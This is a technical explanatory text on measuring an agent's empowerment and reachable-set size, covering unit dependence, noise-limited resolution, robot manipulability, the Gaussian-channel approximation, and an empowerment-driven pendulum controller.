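Real actuators, such as valves, often have a maximum setting rather than an energy budget. Zhao studies systems that move in discrete steps with each input confined to a fixed interval, which makes the reachable set a polyhedron. One of his examples compares two layouts of three gas nozzles that heat a steel ingot, which he models as 12 blocks, each with its own temperature. After four steps the reachable volumes are 0.106 and 0.0097, and after nine they are 10,552 and 1,006. Both times the better layout's volume is more than ten times the other's, but spread evenly over 12 dimensions, that is an advantage of only about 22% along each axis.

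Nguyen and colleagues use sets of this kind to design a blended-wing-body aircraft, whose wings merge into its fuselage. The state consists of airspeed, angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), pitch rate and pitch angle. They linearise the motion around level flight and optimise the aircraft's shape for three different objectives.

The first design maximised the volume of the reachable set, raising it from 0.0262 to 0.546, which is equivalent to stretching all four axes by a factor of 2.1. However, the set's projection onto pitch rate and pitch angle became lopsided. The second design therefore maximised the set's extent along a direction that combines those two variables, raising it from 0.765 to 1.40. The third maximised volume on condition that this extent grew by at least 80%, and reached a volume of 0.445 and an extent of 1.38. The three designs differ only in the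 half-span of the wing, which is 16.6, 20 and 18.7 metres respectively.

They then simulated a change from climbing to level flight. The pitch angle took 8.8 seconds to settle in the initial aircraft, 4.4 in the volume design, 5.8 in the extent design and 3.8 in the combined design. The volume design had the smallest errors in angle of attack and pitch rate, while the extent design had the smallest error in pitch angle. All three designs overshot the target by more than the initial aircraft did and needed more power to stay in level flight, so neither volume nor extent predicts performance in every respect.

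Nguyen and colleagues also tried an objective from earlier work that raises some eigenvalues of the Gramian and lowers others. The aircraft they optimised this way took 9.65 seconds to settle, compared with 4.36 seconds for one they had optimised for extent in pitch angle alone. The slower aircraft's elevator, the surface that controls pitch, was at its limit throughout the first part of the manoeuvre. The Gramian accounts for a limit on total energy but not for how far an elevator can turn. The comparison is only weak evidence of how an aircraft optimised for the ellipsoid's volume would have performed, because it covers a single manoeuvre by one simulated aircraft and the objective was not that volume.

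The state mixes metres per second with radians, but changing the units cannot change which design has the largest volume. Extent is more sensitive to units because the chosen direction combines radians with radians per second. If time were measured in minutes, the same two coefficients would define a different direction.

### Metres and radians in robot arms

Roboticists have argued for decades about similar scores for robot arms. The Jacobian J of an arm is the matrix that converts its joint speeds into the velocity of its hand. If the squared joint speeds sum to at most 1, the possible hand velocities fill an ellipsoid, with JJᵀ in place of W. Tsuneo Yoshikawa's 1985 manipulability index, √(det JJᵀ), is proportional to the ellipsoid's volume. The index can rank states because J changes with the arm's posture. For a planar arm with two one-metre links, it equals |sin θ|, where θ is the elbow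 angle. It is 1 when the elbow forms a right angle and 0 when the arm is straight, since the hand then cannot move along the line of the arm.

A hand in three dimensions also turns, so its velocity has three components in metres per second and three in radians per second. In *Robot Manipulatability*, Doty and colleagues (1995) argue that dexterity measures throughout the robotics literature, including those based on eigenvalues and singular values, have fundamental problems. *Manipulator Differential Kinematics* (2022) recommends computing the index from only the translational rows or only the rotational rows of the Jacobian. According to *Feasibility Distance Fields for Heterogeneous Constraints in Robot Configuration Space* (2026), a score that combines the two needs an explicit metric or a characteristic length, which sets how many metres count as much as one radian.

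The characteristic length can change which posture ranks higher by its shorter half-axis. Suppose that in posture P a hand can move at up to 0.1 metres per second and turn at up to 1 radian per second, while in posture Q the limits are 0.3 and 0.2. With a characteristic length of 1 metre, the shorter half-axis is 0.1 for P and 0.2 for Q, so Q is better in its worst direction. With a length of 10 centimetres, the values are 0.1 and 0.02, so P is better. The product of the half-axes is larger for P in both cases. Mixed units therefore make the value of a volume hard to interpret, but changing the unit for the hand's velocity does not change how postures rank by volume.

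If an arm has more joints than it needs, even the volume can depend on the units used for joint speeds. Suppose a sliding joint and a rotary joint both move a hand along a rail. In posture P, each metre per second of sliding adds 1 metre per second to the hand's speed, and each radian per second of turning adds 0.2. In posture Q, the contributions are 0.5 and 0.6. The index is √(1² + 0.2²) = 1.02 for P and 0.78 for Q. If the sliding speed is measured in millimetres per second instead, each unit of sliding adds almost nothing, and the index is 0.20 for P and 0.60 for Q, so Q now scores higher than P. Scaling each joint's speed by its actual maximum would remove the dependence on units.

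The same problem can change how a robot moves. The Moore-Penrose inverse, a common way to find joint speeds for a desired hand velocity, picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared speeds. If the robot has both linear and rotary joints, that sum adds squared metres per second to squared radians per second. In *Choosing the Correct Generalized Inverse for the Numerical Solution* (2023), a robot with five degrees of freedom follows a different path when the unit for its linear joints changes from metres to millimetres. An inverse that treats the two kinds of variable separately gives the same path in both units. *A Generalized Matrix Inverse with Applications to Robotic Systems* (2018) reports the same advantage when the unit changes from metres to centimetres and the coordinate frame turns by 30 degrees.

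van den Doel and Pai (1995), in *Performance Measures for Constrained Systems*, make the choice explicit. They build their scores from one metric for the arm's configurations and another for the space in which it works, and say that both should suit the task. The scores then no longer depend on how one writes down the coordinates, but they do depend on those metrics. Separating the rows of the Jacobian avoids comparing metres with radians, but it loses information. A hand that can move fast and turn fast, though never both at once, would score the same as one that can do both together.

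### Flat sets and projections

Regions of equal volume can have very different shapes. A corridor 80 units long and 0.1125 units high has the same area as the room, but an agent in it can hardly move sideways. *A Riemannian Metric for Geometry-Aware Singularity Avoidance by Articulated Robots* (2021) criticizes the manipulability index for the same reason, since the index can have an acceptable value for a long ellipsoid even when one axis is close to zero.

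If the height is exactly zero, so is the area, and a corridor of any length scores below any room with positive area, however small. The reachable set has zero area whenever the agent has too few independent ways to influence its state within the horizon. One example is a cart whose state is its position and velocity. In each step, its position increases by its old velocity, and the agent adds between −1 and 1 to its velocity. After one step, the position does not depend on the agent's choice, so the reachable set is a line segment with zero area. After two steps, it is a parallelogram with an area of 4.

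Zhao solves this by reporting two numbers, the dimension of the reachable set and its volume within that dimension. Sets of higher dimension rank first, and volume decides between sets of equal dimension. A coin-sized room still ranks above an endless line, but lines can now be compared with one another. However, their ranking can now change with the units. A segment 3 units long in x ranks above one 2 units long in y, but if the unit for x doubles in length, the values become 1.5 and 2. Adding a margin of width r also gives flat sets a positive area, but it requires choosing r.

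One can also project the set onto fewer coordinates. After one step, the cart's reachable set has length 2 in velocity and length zero in position. The corridor has length 8 along x and 0.5 along y, while the room has length 3 along both. Choosing a projection means deciding that the remaining coordinates do not matter.

A projection also differs from a slice through the middle of the set. For a robot arm, a projection shows how fast the hand can move in a direction if it may also drift sideways, and a slice shows how fast it can move in that direction alone. *Joint-Angle Invariance of Jacobian-Based Performance Indices for Serial Robotic Manipulators* (2026) lists indices of manipulability along a line, within a plane and over larger subspaces, all of which measure slices. Turned by 45 degrees, the corridor's ellipse extends 2.83 units from its centre along x in projection but only 0.35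 in a slice. The room's circle extends 1.5 units in both cases, which is less than the ellipse in projection but more in a slice.

### Infinitely many dimensions

The temperature along a metal rod has a value at every point, so its state space has infinitely many dimensions. Volume has no useful counterpart in such a space. A ball of radius 1 contains infinitely many separate balls of radius 1/4, one on each axis, centred halfway between the large ball's centre and its surface. If the small balls all have the same positive volume, the large ball has infinite volume. If they all have zero volume, so does any set that countably many of them can cover.

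Nakabe and Sato keep a finite number n of dimensions of the reachable set and multiply the n largest eigenvalues of the Gramian. The square root of this product is proportional to the volume of a slice through the set along its n longest axes. They use the score to divide a fixed amount of input among parts of a system, such as heaters along a rod. Any finite n is allowed, but letting n go to infinity does not give a usable score, because the eigenvalues tend to zero and the logarithm of their product goes to minus infinity.

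The choice of n can reverse a ranking. With n = 1, the corridor's ellipse scores higher than the room's circle (16 versus 2.25). With n = 2, it scores lower (1 versus 5.06). The choice between volume and energy also matters. In Nakabe and Sato's experiment with the heat equation, the volume score rated the parts of the system about equally, while the energy score tended to distinguish between them.

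Distance carries over more easily, since one can define the distance between two temperature profiles without defining volume. Kang and Xu apply their ambiguity in control to a rod that an agent heats at one end, with the temperature capped at 2 everywhere. The targets are arch-shaped profiles, and for an arch with a peak of 1.2, the closest profile the agent can produce is off by almost 40%. They represent the rod by 31 points and multiply the sum of squared errors by the spacing between points. Without that factor, doubling the number of points would roughly double the sum, so refining the grid would make a fixed tolerance stricter.

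## How noise sets the resolution of empowerment

A thermometer accurate to a tenth of a degree cannot distinguish 20.01 degrees from 20.02, so an agent that relies on it cannot perceive any difference between choosing one temperature and choosing the other. Noise of this kind limits how many outcomes count as different, which keeps empowerment finite on a continuum without a grid. The analyst has to specify the size and shape of the noise and where it enters, and each of these choices can affect the ranking.

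### Entropy on a continuum

For a continuous outcome S with probability density f, differential entropy takes the place of ordinary entropy:

h(S) = −∫ f(s) log f(s) ds

If S is equally likely to fall anywhere in a region of volume V, then f = 1/V and h(S) = log V. No other distribution over the region has higher differential entropy, so the maximum is 2 bits for the corridor and 3.17 bits for the room. Unlike ordinary entropy, differential entropy can be negative. It is −1 bit for a uniform distribution over an interval of length 1/2, and minus infinity for an outcome that always falls on the same point.

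Differential entropy also depends on the coordinates. Multiplying the outcome by an invertible matrix M adds log |det M|, so converting metres to centimetres adds 6.64 bits per axis. *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Capacity of Amplitude-Constrained MIMO Channels* (Dytso, Goldenbaum and colleagues, 2017) uses this rule for antenna signals. A nonlinear change of coordinates adds the average logarithm of the local stretching factor.

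Empowerment is the maximum of a difference between two such entropies, the mutual information:

I = h(S) − h(S given the action)

Mutual information doesn't depend on the coordinates. It is the entropy of the outcomes minus their average entropy once the action is known. Changing coordinates shifts both terms by the average logarithm of the stretching factor, which is the same whether or not one first groups the outcomes by action, so the difference doesn't change.

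### Infinite capacity without noise

Suppose the agent lands exactly where it aims and its sensors are exact. From A, it can pick k targets along the corridor, and each produces a different reading, so the choice conveys log₂ k bits. Since k has no limit, empowerment at A is infinite. In terms of entropies, h(S) is at most 2 bits, but h(S given the action) is minus infinity, because each action leads to a single point. Empowerment is also infinite in the room, and even in a gap where the agent can move only a tiny distance.

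A simulation usually offers finitely many actions, so empowerment has a finite maximum. If the agent chooses among five accelerations at each of four steps, it has 625 action sequences. As long as no two of them end in exactly the same state, its empowerment is log₂ 625, or 9.29 bits. An agent wedged between two walls therefore gets the same score as one in an open field, even if the wedged agent's end positions differ only in the tenth decimal place.

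*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) notes this problem and adds Gaussian noise with a small variance to deterministic simulations. It interprets the noise as a limit on the resolution of the agent's actions or sensors, which it considers a natural assumption for a physical robot. Empowerment then becomes the logarithm of an effective number of outcomes. If two actions lead to points four standard deviations apart, a choice between them gives 0.91 bits of empowerment. This falls to 0.49 bits at two standard deviations and 0.16 bits at one.

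Jung and his co-authors illustrate the idea of an effective number with a small grid world in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. One move in five goes in a random direction. There are 216 three-action sequences, but the empowerment values they plot range from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, or between 5 and 16 reliably different outcomes.

### The small-noise formula

Let the sensors report the landing point with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ along each of n axes. Given the action, the entropy of the reading is (n/2) log(2πeσ²), wherever the agent lands. Empowerment is therefore the largest possible h(S) minus this constant. If σ is tiny compared with the landing set, the errors barely spread the readings beyond the set, so the largest h(S) is close to log V. This gives

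empowerment ≈ log V − (n/2) log(2πeσ²)

*A Geometric Analysis of the AWGN channel with a (σ, ρ)-Power Constraint* (Jog and Anantharam, 2015) proves the formula for a single axis with hard limits at both ends. Smith had earlier inferred it from numerical plots. *A Sphere Packing Bound for Vector Gaussian Fading Channels* (Favano, Ferrari and colleagues, 2021) extends the proof to convex sets in higher dimensions, and its result covers the corridor and the room.

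One can also write the right-hand side as the logarithm of V/(4.13σ)ⁿ, since √(2πe) is about 4.13. In effect, noise divides the landing set into cells 4.13σ wide, and nobody has to choose where to place grid lines. With σ = 0.01, A has the equivalent of 2,342 cells, or 11.19 bits, and B has 5,270, or 12.36 bits. Each halving of σ adds 2 bits to both scores. As σ goes to zero, neither score has a finite limit, but the gap between them tends to log₂(9/4), or 1.17 bits in favour of the room.

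Noise also makes it possible to compare sets that have no volume with sets that do. With σ = 0.01, a line 8 units long scores 7.6 bits and a square room of side 0.1 scores at most 3.6, even though the line has no area. The room scores higher than the line only when σ falls below about 0.0003, because each halving of σ adds 2 bits to the room's score and 1 bit to the line's.

### Noise in place of a base measure

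If the errors differ between axes or are correlated, a covariance matrix Σ replaces σ²:

empowerment ≈ log V − ½ log( (2πe)ⁿ det Σ )

If the sensor readings are recoded by multiplying them by a matrix M, the volume and √det Σ are both multiplied by |det M|, so the two changes cancel. The covariance replaces the base measure because it determines how large a region must be to count as one distinguishable outcome.

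The cancellation occurs only if the analyst converts the noise along with the readings. Replacing the velocity x with the drag it causes, which grows as x², put the corridor ahead on area, 16 to 13.5. An error of σ in the velocity becomes an error of about 2|x|σ in the drag. If the model includes this change in the error, the room keeps its lead of 1.17 bits. If the analyst instead adds noise of a fixed size to the drag, the corridor leads by 0.25 bits in the small-noise limit. Either model can be right, depending on whether the instrument with constant error is a speedometer or a drag gauge.

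A simulator with exact dynamics doesn't determine the resolution of empowerment. Adding equal noise to every state variable assumes that the agent senses equally well all the variables that the programmer happened to store.

Even a change of units can reverse the ranking when the noise is large. Suppose both coordinates are in centimetres and σ is 2 along each axis. The corridor then has the higher empowerment, with at least 0.92 bits to the room's 0.64. Converting y to millimetres but leaving σ at 2 in the code makes the modelled sensor ten times more precise along y. The corridor now measures 8 by 5 and the room 3 by 30, and the room has the higher empowerment, with at least 2.2 bits to the corridor's 1.7 at most.

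Empowerment also depends on whether the noise is in the actions or the sensors, although Jung and colleagues mention both together. Suppose the agent sends a command (u, v), with each coordinate between 0 and 1, that is stretched to fill the corridor from A and the room from B. If the motors add a small error to the command and the sensors are exact, the agent can tell from the sensors exactly which command the motors carried out. Empowerment is then the capacity from the intended to the executed command, which is the same at both states because the motor error is stretched in the same proportion as the command. With sensor noise, empowerment is higher at B because the sensor error does not grow with the room.

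### Noise that varies from place to place

A camera locates nearby objects more accurately than distant ones, so σ often depends on where the agent lands. When the noise is small, a small region ds around the point s contains about

ds / √( (2πe)ⁿ det Σ(s) )

distinguishable outcomes. Adding these up over the whole landing set gives the effective number of outcomes, and empowerment is its logarithm. To attain it, the agent makes all the distinguishable outcomes equally likely, which means aiming more often at places where the sensors are accurate.

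The general version uses the Fisher information matrix F(s), which measures how sharply the distribution of readings changes as s moves. For small Gaussian noise, F is approximately the inverse of Σ, so

empowerment ≈ log ∫ √( det F(s) / (2πe)ⁿ ) ds

The integral of √(det F) is the Fisher-information volume of the set. The distribution with density proportional to √(det F) is called the Jeffreys prior. *Capacity Analysis of Molecular Communications with Ratio Shift Keying Modulation* (2022) applies the one-dimensional formula to signals carried by molecules. *From Bayesian Asymptotics to General Large-Scale MIMO Capacity* (2025) gives a version for any number of dimensions, with the number of receiving antennas in place of 1/σ². Biologists use the same approximation for gene regulation. *Noise and information transmission in promoters with multiple internal states* (2013) computes capacity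 from a gene's average response and the variance around it.

Noise that varies with position can reverse a ranking, however small the noise is. Suppose the sensor sits on the x axis and its error in both directions has a standard deviation of σ(1 + 4|y|). The standard deviation is then σ on the axis, 2σ at the corridor's walls and 7σ at the top and bottom of the room. Dividing each patch of area by (1 + 4|y|)² and summing gives 2 for the corridor and 1.29 for the room. The corridor's empowerment is therefore 0.64 bits higher in the small-noise limit, even though its area is less than half the room's.

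How the noise varies can also determine which coordinate to use. In the money example, the two agents' ranges were 1 to 2 and 10 to 12. If both know their money to within a fixed error of 0.01, the formula gives the first agent 24 distinguishable outcomes and the second 48. If the error is 1% of the amount, it gives them 17 and 4. A percentage error favours the same agent as measuring the range in logarithms, but here the result follows from what the agents can perceive.

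Abbott and Machta (2017), in *A Scaling Law From Discrete to Continuous Solutions of Channel Capacity Problems*, describe Fisher information as a way to measure distance in standard deviations of the noise. Recoding the parameters doesn't change these distances. Repeating a measurement m times multiplies the Fisher information by m, which has the same effect as dividing σ by √m. If the whole set is much shorter than one standard deviation in some direction, that direction is effectively unmeasurable, but the Fisher-information volume treats it as measurable.

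The best choice of targets also changes as the noise grows. In the small-noise limit, the agent spreads its aim over the whole set, but at a fixed noise level along one axis, the best targets are finitely many points. Dytso and colleagues cite a result that aiming only at the two ends is optimal when half the length of the axis is less than 1.671σ. In the corridor, whose half-height is 0.25, the agent should therefore aim only at the upper and lower edges when σ is above 0.15. Abbott and Machta show that on a long axis, the number of targets grows as the 4/3 power of the axis length measured in standard deviations of the noise, so the targets move closer together as the noise falls.

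### Log-volume as a navigation reward

Daubt and Redder use the small-noise argument to remove noise from the definition. They start with a deterministic system and add normally distributed noise of the same size at every state, which makes the noise term in the capacity constant. They conclude that empowerment is highest in the states that maximize h(S) without noise, so they use the logarithm of the reachable volume as the score.

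Since the exact volume is often intractable, they estimate it by simulation:

1. Sample a number of control sequences and simulate each one up to a horizon T. The drone experiments used 150 trajectories of one second each.
2. Record the final positions, separating trajectories that collide from those that do not.
3. Draw a convex hull around the reachable end positions, and estimate its volume.
4. Group the end positions of the colliding trajectories into clusters, draw a hull around each, and subtract the volume of their union.
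5. Take the logarithm of what remains.

Daubt and Redder consider the horizon T more critical than the number of trajectories. If T is too long, every trajectory may collide, and if it is too short, the result is of little use for measuring danger. They suggest setting T to the time the agent needs to stop from its top speed. The method then takes momentum into account, since a drone already flying fast towards a wall has fewer safe end positions than one hovering at the same spot. A convex hull can also include space the agent cannot reach, such as the inside of a bend, unless colliding trajectories happen to mark it.

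The reward is the task reward multiplied by the term log(c × volume). The drone's success rate on the test maps rose as c fell from 10 to 0.5. The term also slowed the drone, which took 6.56 seconds on average to clear the obstacle without it, and 6.91, 7.77 and 7.63 seconds with c = 10, 1 and 0.5. With c = 0.5, the drone spent 86% less time within 10 centimetres of an obstacle than it did without the term. In a separate maze, the agent with the term learned to take a wide path to the target instead of a shorter, narrow one. These results suggest that the reward can make navigation safer in simulation, but the paper reports no significance tests or comparisons with other safety methods.

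Changing the unit of length has the same effect as changing c. In three dimensions, converting metres to centimetres multiplies every volume by a million, so c = 0.5 has the effect that c = 500,000 had before. Using a unit of 37 centimetres instead of a metre multiplies volumes by about 20, which would turn the safest of the three settings into the least safe.

Although a change of units never alters the ranking by log-volume alone, it can alter the ranking by reward. Suppose the task reward is 0.6 at A and 0.4 at B, and c is 0.5. With areas in square metres and natural logarithms, the rewards are

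A: 0.6 × ln(0.5 × 4) = 0.42

B: 0.4 × ln(0.5 × 9) = 0.60

In square centimetres, with the task rewards unchanged, they are 5.9 and 4.3, so the agent now does better at A. Because the number inside the logarithm is larger, the difference in volume matters less relative to the difference in task reward.

The constant c also determines the volume at which the reward changes sign. The logarithm is positive if the volume exceeds 1/c, which is 2 cubic metres for c = 0.5 and 0.1 cubic metres for c = 10. Daubt and Redder give the threshold as c, but this doesn't follow from their formula. Below the threshold, a higher task reward makes the product more negative, so getting closer to the target in a tight space lowers the agent's reward.

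### When the noise level changes the ranking

Daubt and Redder's derivation includes a step that is valid only in the limit of small noise. The agent's reading is the landing point plus noise, so the first term of the capacity should be the entropy of that sum, but they use the entropy of the landing point alone. The two entropies are close when the noise is small compared with the set's width in every direction. Otherwise, the difference between them varies from state to state.

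We can test this on the corridor and the room. If the errors along the two axes are independent, a rectangle's empowerment is the sum of the capacities along its length and width. Dytso and colleagues show that the capacity along a side of length ℓ is between ½ log(1 + ℓ²/(2πeσ²)) and log(1 + ℓ/(4.13σ)). The first two rows of the table use these bounds. The last row also uses a lower bound from aiming only at the ends of each side and an upper bound based on the mean square of the landing points. All values are in bits.

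| σ | Formula, A | Formula, B | Empowerment, A | Empowerment, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.19 | 12.36 | 11.20 to 11.32 | 12.36 to 12.40 |
| 0.1 | 4.55 | 5.72 | 4.93 to 5.49 | 5.75 to 6.09 |
| 2 | −4.09 | −2.92 | 0.92 to 0.99 | 0.64 |

The room has higher empowerment at σ = 0.1 and the corridor has higher empowerment at σ = 2, so the noise level affects which state ranks first. The formula misses this reversal because it puts the room 1.17 bits ahead at every noise level. At σ = 2 it also gives negative values, which are impossible for a capacity. The corridor's height at that noise level is a quarter of a standard deviation and contributes about 0.01 bits, but the formula subtracts 4 bits for it.

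Jog and Anantharam show that when the noise is very large, the capacity along an axis approaches a²/(2σ²) nats, where a is half the length of the axis. For a given noise level, a rectangle's empowerment then depends only on the sum of its squared half-lengths. This sum is 16.06 for the corridor and 4.5 for the room, so the corridor's empowerment is about 3.6 times as high. The corridor's ellipse had the larger Gramian trace for the same reason. As the noise grows from very small to very large, empowerment changes from a measure of volume into one that depends mostly on length.

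Log-volume can also give the wrong ranking when the noise is small compared with the agent's range in most directions but not in all of them. If we add a third coordinate, altitude, that the agent can vary by 0.001 from A and by 0.0001 from B, the volumes become 0.004 and 0.0009, and log-volume puts the corridor 2.15 bits ahead. But with σ = 0.01 along all three axes, the sensors can barely detect changes in altitude this small. Altitude therefore adds less than 0.002 bits to the empowerment of each state, and the room's empowerment is still more than one bit higher than the corridor's.

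## Gaussian-channel and sampling approximations of empowerment

The log-volume score fails when the noise is large compared with the agent's range in some direction. Another approximation works at every noise level and takes a fraction of a second to compute, provided the agent's motion is close to linear. It treats the agent as a radio transmitter with several antennas, whose channel capacity engineers can compute exactly. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012), in *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, applied it to empowerment and tested it on a pendulum. The analyst has to limit the size of the actions, and that limit can decide which of two states scores higher.

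### The linear method

The calculation for a single state has five steps.

1. Linearize the motion. Simulate the agent with every action at zero, and work out how much each final sensor reading changes per unit of each action. These rates form a matrix T with a row for each sensor and a column for each action. The readings are then approximately S = TA + Z, where A is the sequence of actions and Z is Gaussian noise. The formula leaves out the readings that would occur without any action, since they are the same whatever the agent chooses.
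2. Whiten the noise, which means rescaling and rotating the readings until the noise has variance 1 in every direction. If the sensors have independent errors, one divides each row of T by the standard deviation of that sensor's error.
3. Find the singular values σ_i of the whitened matrix. Any matrix amounts to a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation, and the singular values are the stretching factors. Each belongs to a separate channel, a pattern of actions that moves the reading along one axis by σ_i per unit.
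4. Divide the input budget P, the limit on the mean square of the whole action sequence, among the channels. Channel i gets P_i = max(μ − 1/σ_i², 0), with μ chosen so that the shares add up to P.
5. Add up the capacities of the channels:

empowerment = Σ ½ log₂(1 + σ_i² P_i)

Engineers call the fourth step water-filling because it resembles pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor. The floor under channel i is at height 1/σ_i², so the strongest channel fills first. A weaker channel gets no signal power until the water level μ rises above its floor.

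Salge and colleagues print the last formula with σ_i in place of σ_i², and repeat this in their later review. The standard formula has the square because σ_i multiplies the size of an action, while P_i is a mean square. Without the square, empowerment would depend on the unit for actions. Recording actions in centimetres instead of metres divides every σ_i by 100 and multiplies P by 10,000, which leaves σ_i² P_i unchanged but multiplies σ_i P_i by 100. The unsquared version is correct only if σ_i is an eigenvalue of TTᵀ, which is the square of a singular value of T.

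### The corridor and the room under an input budget

To apply the method to the running example, let the agent choose two numbers, which the motion stretches to the half-lengths of the landing set. The matrices are

T_A = diag(4, 0.25)

T_B = diag(1.5, 1.5)

where diag lists the entries on the diagonal and the others are zero. Both readings have noise of variance N, so only the ratio P/N matters.

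| P/N | Corridor (bits) | Room (bits) | Share of the corridor's budget spent on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.04 | 1.09 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.67 | 3.61 | 0 |
| 100 | 5.86 | 6.83 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 8.99 | 10.14 | 49% |

The corridor ranks higher below a P/N of about 10.9, and the room ranks higher above it. Below that ratio, the agent in the corridor puts its whole budget into the long axis, where a unit of action moves it 4 units, while the agent in the room splits its budget between two equal, weaker channels. As the budget grows, each doubling adds half a bit for every channel in use. This favours the room, which already uses both channels, whereas the corridor's short axis receives nothing until P/N reaches 15.9. For very large budgets, the room's lead approaches log₂(9/4), or 1.17 bits, the same as its lead in log-volume.

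Using σ_i instead of σ_i² would move the crossing from 10.9 to 4.5 and give the wrong state for any budget between those values.

The scores also depend on the units of the readings if the analyst changes the units but leaves the noise at 1. If the y reading switches to a unit one tenth as large, the matrices become diag(4, 2.5) for the corridor and diag(1.5, 15) for the room, and the room leads at every budget. At P = 1, the room scores 4.03 bits and the corridor 2.61. Converting the noise to the new unit as well restores the original scores.

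Correlated errors can raise both scores. With P/N = 1, a correlation of 0.9 between the errors in x and y raises the corridor's score from 2.04 to 3.21 bits and the room's from 1.09 to 2.29 bits. In the corridor, the agent can barely influence the y reading, so that reading is mostly error, and one can infer most of the error in x from it.

### How gravity changes a pendulum's empowerment

The pendulum has two state variables, its angle φ from the upright position and its angular velocity. At each time step of length Δt, the agent adds some acceleration. Salge and colleagues derive the matrix by hand for three and four steps. For three steps it is

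first row: 2Δt, Δt, 0

second row: 1 + (gΔt²/l) cos Φ, 1, 1

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the pendulum's length and Φ is the angle the pendulum would reach after two steps without any action. The rows give the effects on the final angle and velocity, and the columns belong to the three actions in order. Only the entry with cos Φ depends on the state. With fewer than three steps this entry does not appear, and every state scores the same.

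The derivation has another factor of Δt in front of the matrix, which the final version drops. The final version therefore measures an action by the change in velocity it causes, not by its acceleration. With the same P, the mean-square acceleration can be 49 times as large at a time step of 0.1 seconds as at 0.7 seconds, so comparisons across time steps mix the effect of the time step with the effect of the allowed acceleration.

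Take a one-metre pendulum at rest, with Δt = 0.7 and noise of variance 1. The formula gives these values:

| Position | Larger σ | Smaller σ | Empowerment at P = 0.1 (bits) | Empowerment at P = 10 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 6.16 | 0.50 | 1.13 | 4.43 |
| Hanging down | 4.23 | 1.03 | 0.74 | 4.58 |

Near the top, gravity amplifies an early push. The pendulum tips further and speeds up in the same direction, so its angle and velocity change together along one long axis. Near the bottom, gravity pulls the pendulum back, so an early push leaves it displaced one way but moving the other. A later push changes the angle and velocity in the same direction, so the agent can control the two more independently by combining pushes. The upright position therefore corresponds to the corridor, and the hanging position to the room. The ranking of the two positions reverses at about P = 6.3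 with the three-step matrix and at about P = 1.2 with the four-step matrix.

Salge and colleagues call this reversal an inversion of the empowerment landscape, the map of empowerment over all angles and velocities. They plotted the landscape using the four-step matrix for P = 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. At a time step of 0.7 seconds, a new ridge of high empowerment appears around the hanging position as P increases.

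### What the pendulum did

A simple controller shows how these landscapes affect behaviour. It moves the pendulum towards states with higher empowerment, without being given the goal of reaching the top. A hundred times per simulated second, it tests a range of accelerations between the motor's two extremes. It predicts where the pendulum would be after half a second of each, computes the empowerment of those states, and applies the acceleration that leads to the highest empowerment.

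The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly from the hanging position. In the plotted run, the controller drives the pendulum one way until it can climb no higher, then pushes it back through the bottom and up the other side. The controller repeats this until the pendulum is close to the top, then brakes it and holds it upright. Empowerment ranges only from 0.20 to 0.33 bits over this landscape, so the controller acts on small differences. Empowerment sometimes falls on the way up because the pendulum's momentum carries it through low-empowerment regions that the controller cannot avoid.

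The run was repeated for 15 time steps from 0.1 to 1.5 seconds and 15 values of P from 0.1 to 1.5. The pendulum balanced upright in some runs, kept oscillating in others and stayed at the bottom in the rest. For every value of P, it balanced at one or more of the time steps, so the motor was always strong enough and the failures came from the empowerment landscape.

Very short time steps make the landscape depend almost entirely on the angle. The controller then pushes the pendulum straight towards the top and may get stuck where gravity balances the motor, because swinging back to gain speed has no value in this landscape. At somewhat longer time steps, the pendulum can still overshoot and swing in full circles. Very long time steps make the linear approximation inaccurate and produce spurious ripples in the landscape. When P is large enough for the ridge at the bottom to appear, the controller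 leaves the pendulum hanging there.

Salge and colleagues suspect that the inversion reflects a real change, because it roughly coincides with the motor becoming strong enough to reach any position without swinging. They suggest in their review that an agent with strong actuators does not need to leave the bottom, because it can get anywhere from there. This interpretation is plausible where P describes the motor, as it does in their simulation, which uses the same P to limit the controller's accelerations. It does not justify a ranking that comes from a P chosen for convenience.

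### Comparison with binning, and the cost of each method

Salge and colleagues also computed one-step landscapes by binning the outcomes. They used 36 bins for the angle and 0, 2 or 20 for the speed. Without speed bins, the landscape is a simple wave that depends on the angle. Two bins, for positive and negative speeds, add some structure, and 20 bins produce a landscape similar to one from a Monte Carlo method, which uses random samples instead of bins. They judged the similarity by eye and reported no error measure. If an agent has no speed sensor, the simple wave describes its empowerment better than the detailed landscape does.

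Computing a full empowerment landscape for more than two time steps took days with either binning or Monte Carlo sampling, and less than a second with the linear method. Salge and colleagues do not give a speed-up factor because the methods' settings do not correspond exactly. The peaks and troughs of the landscapes mostly coincide, and the resulting controllers behave similarly. However, these results come from a single system with two state variables, and the agreement is for selected values of P and the time step.

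The linear method doesn't require equations of motion, because regression can estimate T from examples. One test used 625 action sequences per state. When the sequences covered all combinations of five action levels over four steps, the empowerment landscape closely resembled the exact one. With 625 random sequences, the landscape was noisy, and the pendulum left the bottom but usually failed to balance. This may be partly because the regression formula has no constant term. Unless the average outcome is subtracted first, motion that would have happened anyway counts as an effect of the actions. This error cancels in the regular set, where every push has an equal and opposite one, but only approximately with random pushes.

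### Collisions and large actions

The matrix T describes what very small actions do. Suppose an agent on a line can move up to 1 unit in either direction, and a wall stands 0.1 units to its right. A tiny push has the same effect here as in the open, so the linear method gives both places the same empowerment. But the wall reduces the agent's range from 2 units to 1.1, which lowers its empowerment by 0.86 bits if its sensors are accurate. If the agent touches the wall, T isn't defined, because a push to the left moves the agent and a push to the right does not.

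Contact can also create options that T misses. Small actions do not move a box that stands a short distance away, so its row in T is zero, even though a larger action would push it. Salge and colleagues consider such abrupt changes the most serious problem for the method, because they can make the approximation error arbitrarily large. They suggest splitting the motion into several parts, each with its own linear approximation, but do not test this.

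Regression over the full range of actions reduces the problem. For the agent near the wall, a straight line with a constant term, fitted to the outcomes of uniformly random actions, has a slope of 0.57 instead of 1. At high accuracy this lowers the agent's score by 0.80 bits, close to the correct reduction of 0.86 bits. The result depends on which actions one samples, so the sampling range becomes another setting to choose.

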